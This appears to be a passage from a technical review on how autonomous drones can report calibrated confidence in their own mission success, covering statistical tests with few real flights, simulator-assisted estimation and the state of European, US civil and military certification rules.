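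The drone had in effect detected that its original plan was failing, but it did not estimate its chance of success, and its request went to a program instead of a supervisor. All the trials involved blocked navigation, so they also don't show how often the drone would ask for help unnecessarily on a clear route. The researchers leave outdoor flight and wind to future work. The rule would be harder to apply in wind, because a drone making slow progress into a headwind could look much like one stuck behind an obstacle.

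### Whether the confidence transfers too

A controller transfers from simulation if it still completes its missions in real flight. Its confidence transfers if its forecasts are still calibrated there:

$$P_{\text{real}}(\text{success}\mid \text{stated confidence}=c)=c$$

An aircraft can complete missions reliably without accurately forecasting its chances of success, or the reverse. One that failed nine outdoor missions in ten could still be useful to a supervisor if it had forecast a 10% chance of success each time, because the supervisor would have known to leave it on the ground.

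Suppose instead that a controller transfers fairly well, succeeding in nine of ten flights in calm air and five of ten in wind. The table uses the Brier score, where lower is better, to compare three ways of reporting confidence before those 20 flights.

| Stated chance of success | Successful flights | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 14 of 20 | 0.25 |
| 70% every time | 14 of 20 | 0.21 |
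| 90% in calm air, 50% in wind | 14 of 20 | 0.17 |

Every row has the same controller, so counting successes can't show which report is better. The first report is no better than saying 50% every time. Only the third helps a supervisor decide whether to wait for the wind to drop, and showing that it is better requires a record of each forecast and the flight's result.

Simulated and real success rates were close in the FlyMirage trials, although the comparison is rough and the researchers did not present their simulated results as forecasts. The version trained on generated worlds succeeded in 55.4% of simulated tests and in 10 of its 20 real flights (50%). The IndoorUAV version succeeded in 23.6% of simulated tests and in 4 of 20 real flights (20%).

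This match is encouraging but weak evidence that confidence transfers. The simulated tests took place in different locations from the real flights, so the match may be partly luck. A single rate for all missions also can't show which flights will fail. If the FlyMirage version had forecast a 55.4% chance of success before each real flight, its Brier score would have been 0.253, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always forecasting 50%. The IndoorUAV version's single rate also doesn't show the difference between its three successes indoors and its one success outdoors.

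Li and colleagues used the simulated success rates to decide which versions to fly. They did not fly the OpenFly and UAV-Flow versions because their rates were so low that real flights would have been unsafe. This was a reasonable decision, much like the one a supervisor has to make before a launch, but it means nobody knows whether the two lowest forecasts were correct.

Success with a learned world model can also be misleading when the system keeps replacing its predictions with camera observations. *WorldVLN* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone navigation system that predicts how the scene will change over a short stretch of flight, chooses waypoints from that prediction, and flies them. The system then replaces the prediction with what the camera saw. The researchers report that it worked on a real drone without further training.

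A successful flight therefore tests only a series of short predictions. A pre-flight assessment has to predict the whole flight without such corrections, so WorldVLN could fly every route correctly in real air and still forecast the flight poorly.

Real flight data could in principle be used to correct such a forecast. Acharya and colleagues train a group of networks to predict whole trajectories, pick one network at random, and subtract its prediction from what was observed:

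$$\epsilon=y_{\text{observed}}-\hat y_m$$

A second, generative model learns how these differences vary, and the software adds samples from it to later predictions. This is meant to avoid counting the networks' own uncertainty twice, once in the spread of their predictions and again as random noise. On both test problems, including the aircraft, this method predicted trajectories closer to the observed ones than two other methods did.

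The method would need care if the networks had been trained in a simulator and the observations came from real flights, because the differences between the predictions and the observations would include the simulator's errors as well as the effects of chance. For example, if the simulator always understated the drift in a crosswind, the second model would learn that error as part of the weather. Forecasts might improve for winds like those in the flight records, but the software would have no basis for predicting a larger error in a stronger wind.

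Teams that have already flown could test the forecasting software on their existing records by giving it only the information available before each take-off, then comparing its forecast of the outcome with what happened. This would cost far less than new flights. It would work only if the team had recorded the weather forecast and the starting conditions, and had not already used those flights to tune the simulator. The records would also have to include aborted missions and pilot takeovers, since leaving them out would make an overconfident forecast look accurate.

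## How many real flights does it take to check a confidence report?

If a confidence report is calibrated, about 80% of the missions it gives an 80% chance of success will succeed. The number of flights needed to check this depends on how large an error the team wants to detect. Twenty flights can reveal a gross error at one predicted chance of success. Showing with 95% statistical confidence that an aircraft succeeds at least 95% of the time takes 59 flights without a failure, and the result covers only one kind of weather.

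### Reading a reliability table

A reliability table groups flights by their stated chance of success and compares it with the observed rate. This one covers 30 invented flights.

| Stated chance | Flights | Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval for the real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 8 | 80% | 49–94% |
| 70% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 24–76% |
| 30% | 10 | 2 | 20% | 6–51% |

The last column gives Wilson intervals, a standard choice for small samples. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) tabulates them for every possible result of ten robot trials. The aircraft did worse than forecast at all three levels, but each forecast probability lies inside its interval, so no single row proves the report wrong. Combining the rows gives a sharper test. The forecasts imply 9 + 7 + 3 = 19 successes, and the aircraft had 15. If the report were calibrated, there would be about a 6% chance of 15 or fewer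 successes, so the result is suspicious but not conclusive.

The Brier score for these flights is 0.21, and it splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(c_k-o_k)^2-\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(o_k-\bar o)^2+\bar o(1-\bar o)$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of flights at level $k$, $c_k$ is the stated chance, $o_k$ is the observed rate, and $\bar o$ is the success rate over all $N$ flights. The first term is the calibration error. The second measures how well the report separates likely successes from likely failures, and it lowers the score. The third depends only on how many missions succeeded. In this case the score is 0.02 − 0.06 + 0.25 = 0.21. Relabelling the three levels as 80%, 50% and 20% would remove the first term and lower the score to 0.19, although only new flights could show whether the new labels were right.

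Norton and colleagues suggest another measure, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the robot's performance. It helps rank missions, but it can't detect a constant error. A report that overstated every probability by 20 percentage points would have the same correlation as a perfect one.

Suppose a report gives an 80% chance of success when the real chance is 50%. If the team flies 20 such missions and rejects the report after 12 or fewer successes, it will catch the error 87% of the time and wrongly reject a calibrated report 3% of the time. If the real chance is 70%, a test with similar error rates takes roughly 150 flights. Comparing two versions of the software takes even more flights, because both success rates are uncertain. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) estimates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each version.

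Measuring how well a mission went, instead of just whether it succeeded, can reduce the number of flights needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), which covers robot hands, cites a comparison that took 80 trials with pass-or-fail scoring but 18 with a continuous score. For an aircraft, the team could compare the forecast battery level with the real one. Suppose the forecast average is 52%, the real average is 40%, and both have a standard deviation of 23 points. The team would need about 23 flights to detect the error four times out of five, compared with about 35 if it recorded only whether the battery stayed above 40%.

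### Turning GOA into a probability

None of these tests works directly on a GOA score, because the same score can correspond to different success rates. Rescaling GOA to run from 0 to 1 doesn't solve this. In the gusty batch used earlier to compare forms of report, the rescaled score would be about 77%, although only 60% of the rollouts succeeded.

The simplest solution is to report the share of rollouts that meet the threshold. A small correction helps when that share is near 0% or 100%. If all 25 rollouts succeed, adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure gives 26/27, or 96%, instead of 100%, which 25 runs can't justify.

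The team could instead fit a curve to past flights, for example

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\cdot\text{GOA})}}$$

and choose $a$ and $b$ to match the outcomes. The curve would also correct a steady bias in the simulator. But a curve fitted for "at least three sites" may be wrong for "at least 40% of the battery". The flights used to fit it also can't be used to test it, because the curve has already been adjusted to their results.

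### Flights without a failure

For a high stated confidence, a common approach is to fly until the team has enough successes in a row. If the real success rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent flights all succeed is $p^n$. The lowest rate that still gives such a run at least a 5% chance is the 95% lower bound:

$$p_{\text{low}}=0.05^{1/n},\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln p_{\text{low}}}$$

If all 25 of 25 flights succeed, the bound is $0.05^{1/25}$, or about 89%. The same limit applies to simulated rollouts, so a batch of 25, the number used in the 2025 experiment, supports a success rate of only about 89% in the simulator, even if every rollout succeeds.

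| Success rate to demonstrate | Flights needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 89% | 25 or 26 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

These are one-sided bounds, which allow a 5% risk of overstating the success rate. A two-sided interval allows only 2.5% at each end, so its lower bound is smaller. *Physical AI* uses a two-sided interval for 20 successes in 20 trials and gets a lower bound of 83.2%, compared with 86% for the one-sided bound.

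A test that allows no failures also rejects many good aircraft. An aircraft that succeeds on 98% of flights has only a 30% chance of completing 59 flights without a failure. Allowing one failure raises the requirement from 59 flights to 93, but gives that aircraft a better chance of passing.

### Why the weather multiplies the cost

The team has to check each kind of weather separately to find a report that is accurate on calm days but overconfident on windy ones. Three ranges of wind speed, each with steady or gusty air, make six cells. At 59 flights per cell, the team needs 354 flights, or 1,794 if the target is 99%. Even an aircraft that succeeds 99% of the time in every cell would have only about a 3% chance of completing all 354 without a failure.

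Adding more conditions soon makes the full test impractical. In *AutoODD*, Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025) tested software that detects other aircraft in camera images. They varied the time of day, cloud, background, season and weather, which gave 1,440 combinations. Flying each one 59 times would take almost 85,000 flights. They used generated images, and a language model chose each new case using a statistical model of earlier failures. This found failures faster than a random search. A team could use the same approach to find winds worth testing in flight, but shouldn't calculate a success rate from cases chosen because they seemed likely to fail.

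The count also assumes that flights are independent. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may be correlated through shared setups, operators or continuous operation. Ten flights on one afternoon share the same weather system, battery charger and crew. If outcomes on the same day have a correlation of 0.2, a standard correction divides the number of flights by $1+(10-1)\times0.2=2.8$. The 59 flights would then provide about as much evidence as 21 independent flights.

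### What more computing can fix

Running more simulated flights does not make up for having so few real ones, because it reduces only the sampling error in a forecast and leaves the simulator's own error unchanged.

Robot experiments show both effects. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports that testing from 200 random starting states made the confidence intervals on simulated results much narrower. In *CoRMA* (2026), a robot controller was almost perfect in simulation at meshing gears and inserting pegs but succeeded in only 25% and 12.5% of real trials, respectively, a gap that more simulated trials would not have revealed.

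### Combining a few real flights with many simulated ones

Simulated runs can still help if the team measures how wrong they are. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method, does this by pairing each real flight with a simulated run of the same mission. In Badithela, Snyder and colleagues' *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), the estimate of the real success rate is

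$$\hat\mu=\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)}_{\text{correction from paired flights}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j}_{\text{average of extra simulated runs}}$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a real success and 0 for a failure, $f$ is the simulated result, $n$ is the number of pairs and $N$ is the number of extra simulated runs. For example, suppose 88% of 1,000 extra runs succeed. In 40 pairs, the simulator has 35 successes and the real aircraft 32, so the correction is −3/40, or −7.5 points. The estimate is 80.5%.

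The correction removes the simulator's average bias, but 40 pairs measure that bias imprecisely. The standard error of the estimate is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)}{n}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N}}$$

If an aircraft succeeds on 80% of flights, 40 real flights without a simulator give a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/40}$, or 0.063, on its estimated success rate. If a simulator agrees with the real result 90% of the time, with its errors split evenly between the two directions, the difference $Y-f$ between the real and simulated results is 1 for 5% of flights, −1 for another 5% and 0 for the rest. The variance of this difference is 0.1, so adding unlimited simulated runs to the 40 real flights reduces the standard error only to $\sqrt{0.1/40}$, or 0.05.

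| Simulator's agreement with reality | Standard error from 40 flights | Real flights alone that would match it |
|---|---|---|
| no simulator | 0.063 | 40 |
| 95% | 0.035 | 128 |
| 90% | 0.050 | 64 |
| 84% | 0.063 | 40 |
| 80% | 0.071 | 32 |

The simulator makes this estimate worse if it agrees with the real result in less than 84% of cases. The limit is this high because most missions succeed, so even a simulator that picked success at random 80% of the time, without modelling the flight, would agree with the real result in 68% of cases.

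In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduce this risk by giving the simulator a weight that depends on its correlation, $\rho$, with reality. At the best weight, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1-\frac{N}{N+n}\rho^2\right)$$

In the worked case, a simulator with 90% agreement has a correlation of 0.69, which lowers the standard error slightly further, to 0.046. The right weight for a simulator with no correlation is zero, which leaves the estimate unchanged, but the team has to estimate that weight from the same few pairs.

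### How many real trials the published methods saved

Badithela and colleagues tested their method, SureSim, on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. In the first test, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulated ones, the average width of the 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16, which saved just over 25% of the real trials. In another test, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. When they left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about zero and the simulator saved no real trials.

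Luo and colleagues had a far better result with self-driving cars. They estimated the average distance to the nearest other vehicle at intersections as precisely with 138 paired samples and 781 extra simulated ones as with 807 real samples. The correlation was 0.995. Their simulator reconstructed the scenes from recordings of the real drives, so it started with detailed data on each situation.

Their test with a four-legged robot is a better warning for aircraft. The correlation between real and simulated speed errors was 0.07, and 200 pairs of real and simulated trials were no more informative than 200 real trials alone. The researchers then used 50 of the pairs to learn a mapping from simulated to real results, which raised the correlation to 0.62. By their formula, 145 pairs should match 200 real trials, but that count excludes the 50 used to learn the mapping. With those included, the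 variance fell by only about 6%.

For an aircraft, the correlation between simulated and real results would depend on how well the team could reproduce the wind. *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning based Autonomous Blimp Control* (2022) compares two real flights that had the same plan but met gusts at different times. Random gusts in a simulated run would also differ in timing from those in the real flight. Badithela and colleagues made their simulated results steadier by averaging over 20 slightly different starting positions, and an aircraft team could similarly average over many random gusts.

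The wind data for the paired missions and the extra simulated missions must also come from the same kind of source. If the team simulates the paired missions with wind measured aboard the aircraft but the extra missions with forecast wind, the correction measured on the pairs may be wrong for the extra missions. A mast at the test site would avoid this because it records the wind whether or not anyone flies. The team could pick flight days at random from the calendar and simulate missions for all the other days.

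The same formula can estimate the average Brier score, which also lies between 0 and 1. The Brier score would test the forecasts more directly than an overall success rate does, but the number of real flights saved would again depend on the correlation between simulated and real scores.

### Stopping early

*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) presents a method that uses a simulator and lets a team stop after any number of real trials. The method places imaginary bets against each possible success rate and rules out a rate once the bets against it have grown to 20 times the starting stake. The remaining rates form a 95% confidence interval. The simulator only sets the size of the bets, so a poor simulator widens the interval but does not weaken the 95% guarantee, which holds if the real trials are independent and come from the same conditions. Chen and Weng demonstrate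 the method only on synthetic examples.

A simple version of the idea can test for overconfidence even when the stated chance of success changes from flight to flight. The team starts with a stake of 1 and, for a stated chance $c$, multiplies it by $c$ after a success and by $1+c$ after a failure. If the report is calibrated, the stake doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. If the stated chance is always 80% and the aircraft succeeds nine times and fails nine times, the stake ends at $(0.8\times1.8)^9$, or about 27, so the team can reject the report after 18 flights.

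### The missions nobody flies

Cancelled missions can hide a large error in the reports. Suppose the software gives 60 missions an 80% chance of success and 40 missions a 40% chance, and the supervisor cancels the second group. If the aircraft would have completed 70% of the cancelled missions, the records would still show a well-calibrated report, and the team would have lost 28 successes.

Flying a random quarter of the cancelled missions would provide some evidence. If seven of those ten flights succeed, the 95% interval is 40% to 89%, so the team still couldn't confidently reject the 40% forecast. Each of these flights has to count four times in the overall success rate because it represents four cancelled missions.

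A supervisor's judgement also affects which missions take place. If the supervisor cancels one of two missions with the same stated chance of success because of a dark cloud, the flown missions will be easier than average and the report will look too cautious. Accuracy versus rejection curves, which Norton and colleagues list among their measures, show how performance on accepted tasks changes as a robot rejects more tasks. They are useful for choosing a limit but can't show whether the rejected tasks would have failed.

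### Test days that are too calm

A team has good reasons to test in calm weather, because crashes are expensive and strong wind makes it harder for a safety pilot to take over. But the success rate in tests can then be much higher than in service. Suppose an aircraft succeeds in 95% of missions on calm days and 60% on windy days. If 36 of 40 test flights take place on calm days, the expected success rate is about 92%. In service with equal numbers of calm and windy days, it would be about 78%.

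The team can correct the average by giving windy flights more weight, but it would have only four. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 12 points, compared with 6 points if half the test flights had been windy. Weighting can't help with winds in which nobody has flown. Luo and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their method, which assumes that both real and simulated samples come from the conditions the system will meet in use.

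### A staged trial

A trial of about 160 flights could reveal large errors in a confidence report without having to prove 95% reliability in every kind of weather.

1. **Fix the rules.** The team freezes the software and defines success, the weather cells and the safety limits. A takeover by the safety pilot counts as a failure. Several thousand simulated missions then check that the forecasts are at least calibrated inside the simulator.
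2. **Record every report before take-off.** The record contains the software version, the forecast and measured wind, the starting conditions, the number of rollouts and the stated chance of success. Somebody outside the flight team keeps a time-stamped copy.
3. **Fly 40 missions to prepare.** These take place in light and moderate wind. The team uses them to fit any conversion from GOA to probability and to measure how well the simulator agrees with reality. They don't count in the final test.
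4. **Fly 120 missions to test the report.** Each of the six weather cells gets 20, starting with the calmest, with no more than two flights per cell on one day. The team draws missions at random and flies them whatever the report says, within the safety limits. The safety pilot doesn't see the report, because a pilot who expected a failure might take over sooner and make a low forecast look correct.
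5. **Check each cell before moving to stronger wind.** The team compares the number of successes with the sum of the stated chances. If the stake in the betting test reaches 20, it stops, repairs the software and starts that cell again with new flights.

If each cell has a 3% risk of wrongly rejecting a calibrated report, the risk of at least one wrong rejection in six cells is about 18%. The betting test has a similar problem, so a team that wants to limit this risk to 5% for the whole trial should require a stake of 120 in each cell instead of 20. The team would then need more flights to detect the same error, or have to accept a greater chance of missing it.

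## What stands in the way of certification?

Certification is an authority's formal finding that a design meets the safety rules for its intended use. A flight trial would supply part of the evidence for a confidence report, but civil authorities have not yet settled how a manufacturer should specify or prove a learned model's ability to assess its own limits. This matters less if the software only advises a supervisor, because it then needs much less evidence than software that can turn the aircraft around.

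### One wrong report in three roles

A gust front is the leading edge of the cool air that flows out of a thunderstorm. As it passes, the wind can strengthen and change direction within a minute.

Suppose an aircraft with an airspeed of 15 m/s and a 30-minute battery has to photograph a site 6 km away. The forecast gives a 3 m/s tailwind on the way out, so the round trip should take 14 minutes, and the software reports "very good". When the aircraft is 2 km out, a gust front overtakes it and the tailwind rises to 12 m/s. The aircraft reaches the site early, but its ground speed on the way home is only 3 m/s, and the battery runs out about 1.4 km short.

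If the report is advice, the supervisor can still check the weather radar and cancel the flight. This safeguard is limited, because participants in the grid study tended to follow confidence labels even when the software chose them at random.

If a good report is a condition for launch, the false "very good" meets that condition. How dangerous this is depends on the other launch conditions. A separate rule against launching near thunderstorms would stop this flight whatever the software reported. Without such a rule, the software may be the only barrier. A false "very bad" cancels a mission but harms nobody.

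The aircraft has to turn back within about 100 seconds of the front's arrival to get home, so a score that stays at "very good" for two minutes would trigger an automatic return too late. A false "very bad" is also more serious when the score triggers the return, because it could send the aircraft back through bad weather it had already passed.

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union's aviation safety agency divides AI into four levels by how people and software share the work (EASA, 2026). Level 0 has no link to decisions. Level 1 supports people, Level 2 acts automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 operates with little or no real-time human intervention.

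| Role of the report | What else must fail before harm occurs | Probable EASA level |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | the supervisor's own judgement | 1 |
| Condition for launch | any separate launch limits | 2 |
| Automatic return | any separate battery or position monitor | 2 if the supervisor can overrule it in time, otherwise 3 |

Assurance levels apply the same principle to conventional aircraft software. They run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions with no effect on safety. Levels closer to A require more thorough development and testing.

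EASA also distinguishes AI-based tools whose output somebody fully and independently verifies from tools whose output people rely on without such a check. The first group may need no formal qualification. A pre-flight assessment on a laptop could belong to either group. A supervisor can compare the forecast wind with a weather report in a minute, but can't verify 25 simulated flights by looking at them.

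### European rules and the joint industry standard

Europe has no finished rules for certifying learned models in aircraft. EASA has developed its approach through concept papers. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. The proposed Issue 03, which EASA opened for comment in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, including operations in which the user is remote or absent. Concept papers are guidance, but EASA already applies the first two issues to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular design whose features the ordinary rules don't cover.

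The guidance relies on two descriptions of operating conditions. The operational domain covers the whole system, and the operational design domain (ODD) covers its learned component. For a competency-aware aircraft, the operational domain might include the strongest surface wind in which the team may launch. The ODD would include the range of winds in which the world model is designed to predict the aircraft's motion.

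Issue 02 also comes close to competency self-assessment. In its guidance on explainability, EASA asks that a system be able to indicate how reliable its output is, using measurements or an estimate of uncertainty. This is a narrower task than forecasting a mission, because an aircraft can make reliable short-term predictions and still be behind schedule.

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Manufacturers would have to show that a system works safely within its declared operational domain and tell users its limitations and assumptions. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September EASA still had to respond to them. A second proposal will apply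 the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference list unmanned aircraft manufacturers among the affected parties.

The first proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and leaves reinforcement learning for later, according to *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* by Avionics and Testing Innovations. The aircraft in the 2025 experiment is a borderline case because its confidence report depends on both a world model and a planner. The world model learned from recorded flights in which the correct next state was known, which is supervised learning and within the proposal's scope. But the planner uses that model to seek reward, as in reinforcement learning.

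The EU has also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems built into products, which now start in August 2028, according to Pala (2026) in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*.

Manufacturers usually demonstrate compliance by following an industry standard that the authorities accept. For machine learning, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aerospace standards, has been preparing one, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. After publication, an authority would still have to accept the standard as a means of compliance before it had legal force. Like EASA's guidance, the draft uses an ODD to describe the conditions for the learned component. EUROCAE listed a separate study of the gaps for reinforcement learning,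 with a target date of June 2027. Neither document is about mission forecasting.

For many small aircraft, the more immediate hurdle is getting permission for a particular operation. European authorities commonly use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators that released version 2.5 in 2024. Operators in the EU can use SORA to show that they meet the drone regulation, though it isn't itself a law.

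SORA combines the risk to people on the ground with the risk of a mid-air collision, and assigns the operation a level from I to VI. Each level has a list of safety objectives. An aircraft with a wingspan of 2.6 m and a top speed of 30 m/s, flying over land with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, would start at ground risk class 4. In airspace with little other traffic, that leads to level III. Over a controlled area with no bystanders, the same aircraft could qualify for level II, and the operator would need less evidence even though the software would be no more accurate.

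One SORA objective has the operator define weather limits that the crew can measure, and stay within them. Another covers the aircraft's design for adverse conditions. SORA has no objective specifically for a system that forecasts its own success, because it is concerned with harm to people. If an aircraft misses three sites but lands safely, the flight counts as safe, even if the aircraft's self-assessment was badly wrong.

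### American civil and military rules

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a plan for AI but no general certification method. Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance* reports that the agency believes the industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles and priorities but has no legal force. It contains no wind limits or test for a confidence report. According to Urban Air Mobility News, applicants should for now disclose their use of AI and discuss a route to certification early.

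The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025) proposes a separate rule, Part 108, for flights beyond the operator's sight. The rule would let manufacturers declare that an aircraft meets standards the agency has accepted, instead of going through full type certification. A "flight coordinator" would oversee largely automated flights, a job much like the supervisor's in competency self-assessment.

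According to the law firm Knobbe Martens (2025), the proposal would make operators meet preflight requirements and follow the manufacturer's instructions. A manufacturer could put wind limits in those instructions. It could perhaps also tell operators to use a competency report, but it would then have to show that the report was good enough for that purpose. Flights would normally have to stay below 400 feet (122 m). The 2025 simulated mission began at 150 m, so it would need special authorisation.

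Part 108 was still not in force in early December 2026. The FAA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July, and its contents were not yet public when Harrison (2026) wrote *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*. The review was still under way on 3 December, four days before a legal deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

US military services approve their own aircraft. Their engineers select airworthiness criteria from a handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, and adapt them to each design. The criteria include a defined flight envelope and operating environment. A commander with the right authority can also accept a risk that a civil regulator would reject. This flexibility helps explain how machine-learning software could fly the X-62A, with pilots aboard, before any civil rule covered such a system.

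The military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, has no special category for competency reports, but it classifies software by how much control it has. Category 4 covers software that informs an operator's decisions but doesn't require the operator to act to prevent an accident. Category 1 covers software that controls dangerous hardware when nobody can intervene. If an accident could kill someone, category 1 software needs the most rigorous of five levels of development and testing, and category 4 software needs the third most rigorous.

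### Writing down what "knows its limits" means

Engineers developing aviation software normally write requirements for what each function must do, trace each one to the design, and test that the finished software meets it. Testing is easy for a requirement such as "turn for home when the battery reaches 30%", but harder when the aircraft must recognize that a mission is beyond its abilities.

Even missions with a 90% chance of success fail one time in ten, so no accurate forecast can meet a requirement never to report "very good" before a failure. Requiring forecasts to be calibrated in each kind of weather is better, but this covers only the kinds of weather that the requirement lists.

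To handle the gust front, the team could require the software to withdraw its old report within 20 seconds of a change of more than 5 m/s in the mean wind. The team would also need to limit unnecessary withdrawals, since software that never gave a confident report would pass every test for overconfidence. Both requirements are good and testable, but they don't cover wet wings, a failing motor or some combination that nobody considered.

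*Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center, argues that certification based on requirements doesn't suit systems developed from data. EASA's answer is "learning assurance", which draws much of the evidence from the data and the training process. Aviation Today (2021) reported that the agency saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a model trained on samples would perform adequately on new data.

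This approach works better for the world model than for the report. Engineers can compare a predicted position with the measured one after every flight, but they can check a stated chance of success only against groups of similar flights. Somebody must also decide which flights are similar.

### Training data that covers the weather

Once developers have defined an operational design domain (ODD), they have to show that the training data represents it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that developers have had no further guidance on how to define ODDs, and proposes a framework for doing so.

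Even a single wind limit needs to be set carefully, because wind speed varies with height. If the crew may launch when a handheld instrument reads up to 7 m/s, the standard height formula gives a wind speed of up to 16.7 m/s at 150 m. A world model trained only up to 7 m/s would therefore be outside its ODD on some flights that the crew's limit allows.

A list of ranges can also hide missing combinations. The data might include every wind speed up to 15 m/s and every wind direction, but contain strong winds only from the west. Each range would look complete, although the model had never been trained on a strong east wind.

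A model's training data might include steady winds of 3 m/s and 12 m/s but no gust front, where the wind can change from one speed to the other within a minute. The operational design domain (ODD) therefore also has to include how fast the wind changes and how long gusts last.

Finally, the aircraft has to detect when it leaves the ODD. Without a sensor for vertical wind, it may be unable to monitor a limit on sinking air directly, even if the limit is correct. A cautious team would replace that limit with one on something the aircraft can measure, such as the extra power needed to hold height. Ice or a weak motor could also increase the power needed, but either would also be a good reason to withdraw the report.

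### When the simulator is part of the product

Engineers have long used simulations as evidence in certification. They check that the software solves its equations correctly, compare its results with measurements, and estimate the remaining error. Under NASA-STD-7009, NASA's standard for models and simulations, teams also rate the quality of the input data and the simulation's history of use.

Such a rating applies to a particular use. A simulator can be accurate enough to train an aircraft to turn towards a site but not to predict its remaining battery charge. The simple battery model in the 2025 experiment was good enough to demonstrate a scoring method, but it would be useless as evidence for a battery limit on a real aircraft.

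Competency self-assessment complicates certification in an unusual way, because the simulator may also produce the report. If Gazebo runs the rollouts before every launch, an error in Gazebo can wrongly unlock an aircraft. The simulator then needs the same scrutiny as other software that can unlock an aircraft, including control over new versions. An open-source robot simulator has many more features than this job requires, and somebody has to check or disable the code for each extra one. A small flight simulator written for one aircraft might be less realistic but easier to approve.

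The wind data supplied to the simulator is as important as the equations inside it. In the gust-front example, even a perfect model of the aircraft would have predicted success if given the 3 m/s forecast. Evidence of credibility therefore has to cover the weather source and the age of its data. It should also cover what the software does when the data doesn't arrive, because a developer could easily make the mistake of letting it reuse yesterday's wind without telling the supervisor.

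### Random sampling in a safety function

The confidence score varies from one batch of rollouts to the next, even when nothing else changes. This is harmless when the supervisor treats the score as an estimate, but it is a problem when the aircraft may launch only if its score reaches a fixed pass mark.

Suppose the pass mark is 20 successes in 25 rollouts, and the mission's long-run success rate across rollouts is 70%. The mission should fail the check, but 19% of batches will pass by luck. If the supervisor can rerun a failed check, for up to three tries in total, the chance of a pass rises to 48%.

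Running 400 rollouts with the same 80% pass mark would cut the chance of a lucky pass to less than one in 10,000, but it would take more than 12 minutes on the laptop used in the 2025 experiment. A faster computer would help, as would requiring that rollouts from a second attempt be added to the first batch instead of replacing it.

Another option is to fix the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random sequence. The same inputs then give the same score, so engineers can repeat a test exactly. But if the seed happens to produce an unrepresentative batch, every repeat will give the same misleading score.

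The aircraft's planner also samples at random in flight, which makes a particular manoeuvre hard to reproduce after an accident. Recording the seed and every input would mostly solve this. Randomness alone need not prevent certification, because an authority can set a limit on the probability of a wrong result. However, that limit would cover only sampling error, not errors in the wind or the world model.

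### Models that change after approval

An approval applies to a defined version of a system, and a model that adapts in flight may no longer match the version the authority examined. The FAA roadmap therefore separates "learned" AI, which no longer changes in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing.

The simplest solution is to freeze the model and approve each update as a new version. This makes the evidence easier to interpret but slows improvement. Suppose a team flies 20 missions a month and needs 59 without a failure to support its claimed success rate. If it updates the model every month and restarts the count each time, it will never reach 59.

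One compromise is to approve the adaptation within set limits. For instance, the software could adjust its wind estimate but leave the main network unchanged, and engineers could test the aircraft with the adjustment at its highest and lowest permitted values. They would also have to test rapid changes between those values, because a system can behave well at both extremes but badly while moving between them.

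An aircraft keeps changing after its software is frozen. Batteries lose capacity, propellers wear, and crews attach new payloads, any of which can make an old confidence report too optimistic. EASA lists performance monitoring and data drift detection among the things authorities should ask about after deployment. A competency-aware aircraft is well suited to this because each mission produces a forecast and a result. The operator only has to keep both, including the forecasts for missions it cancels.

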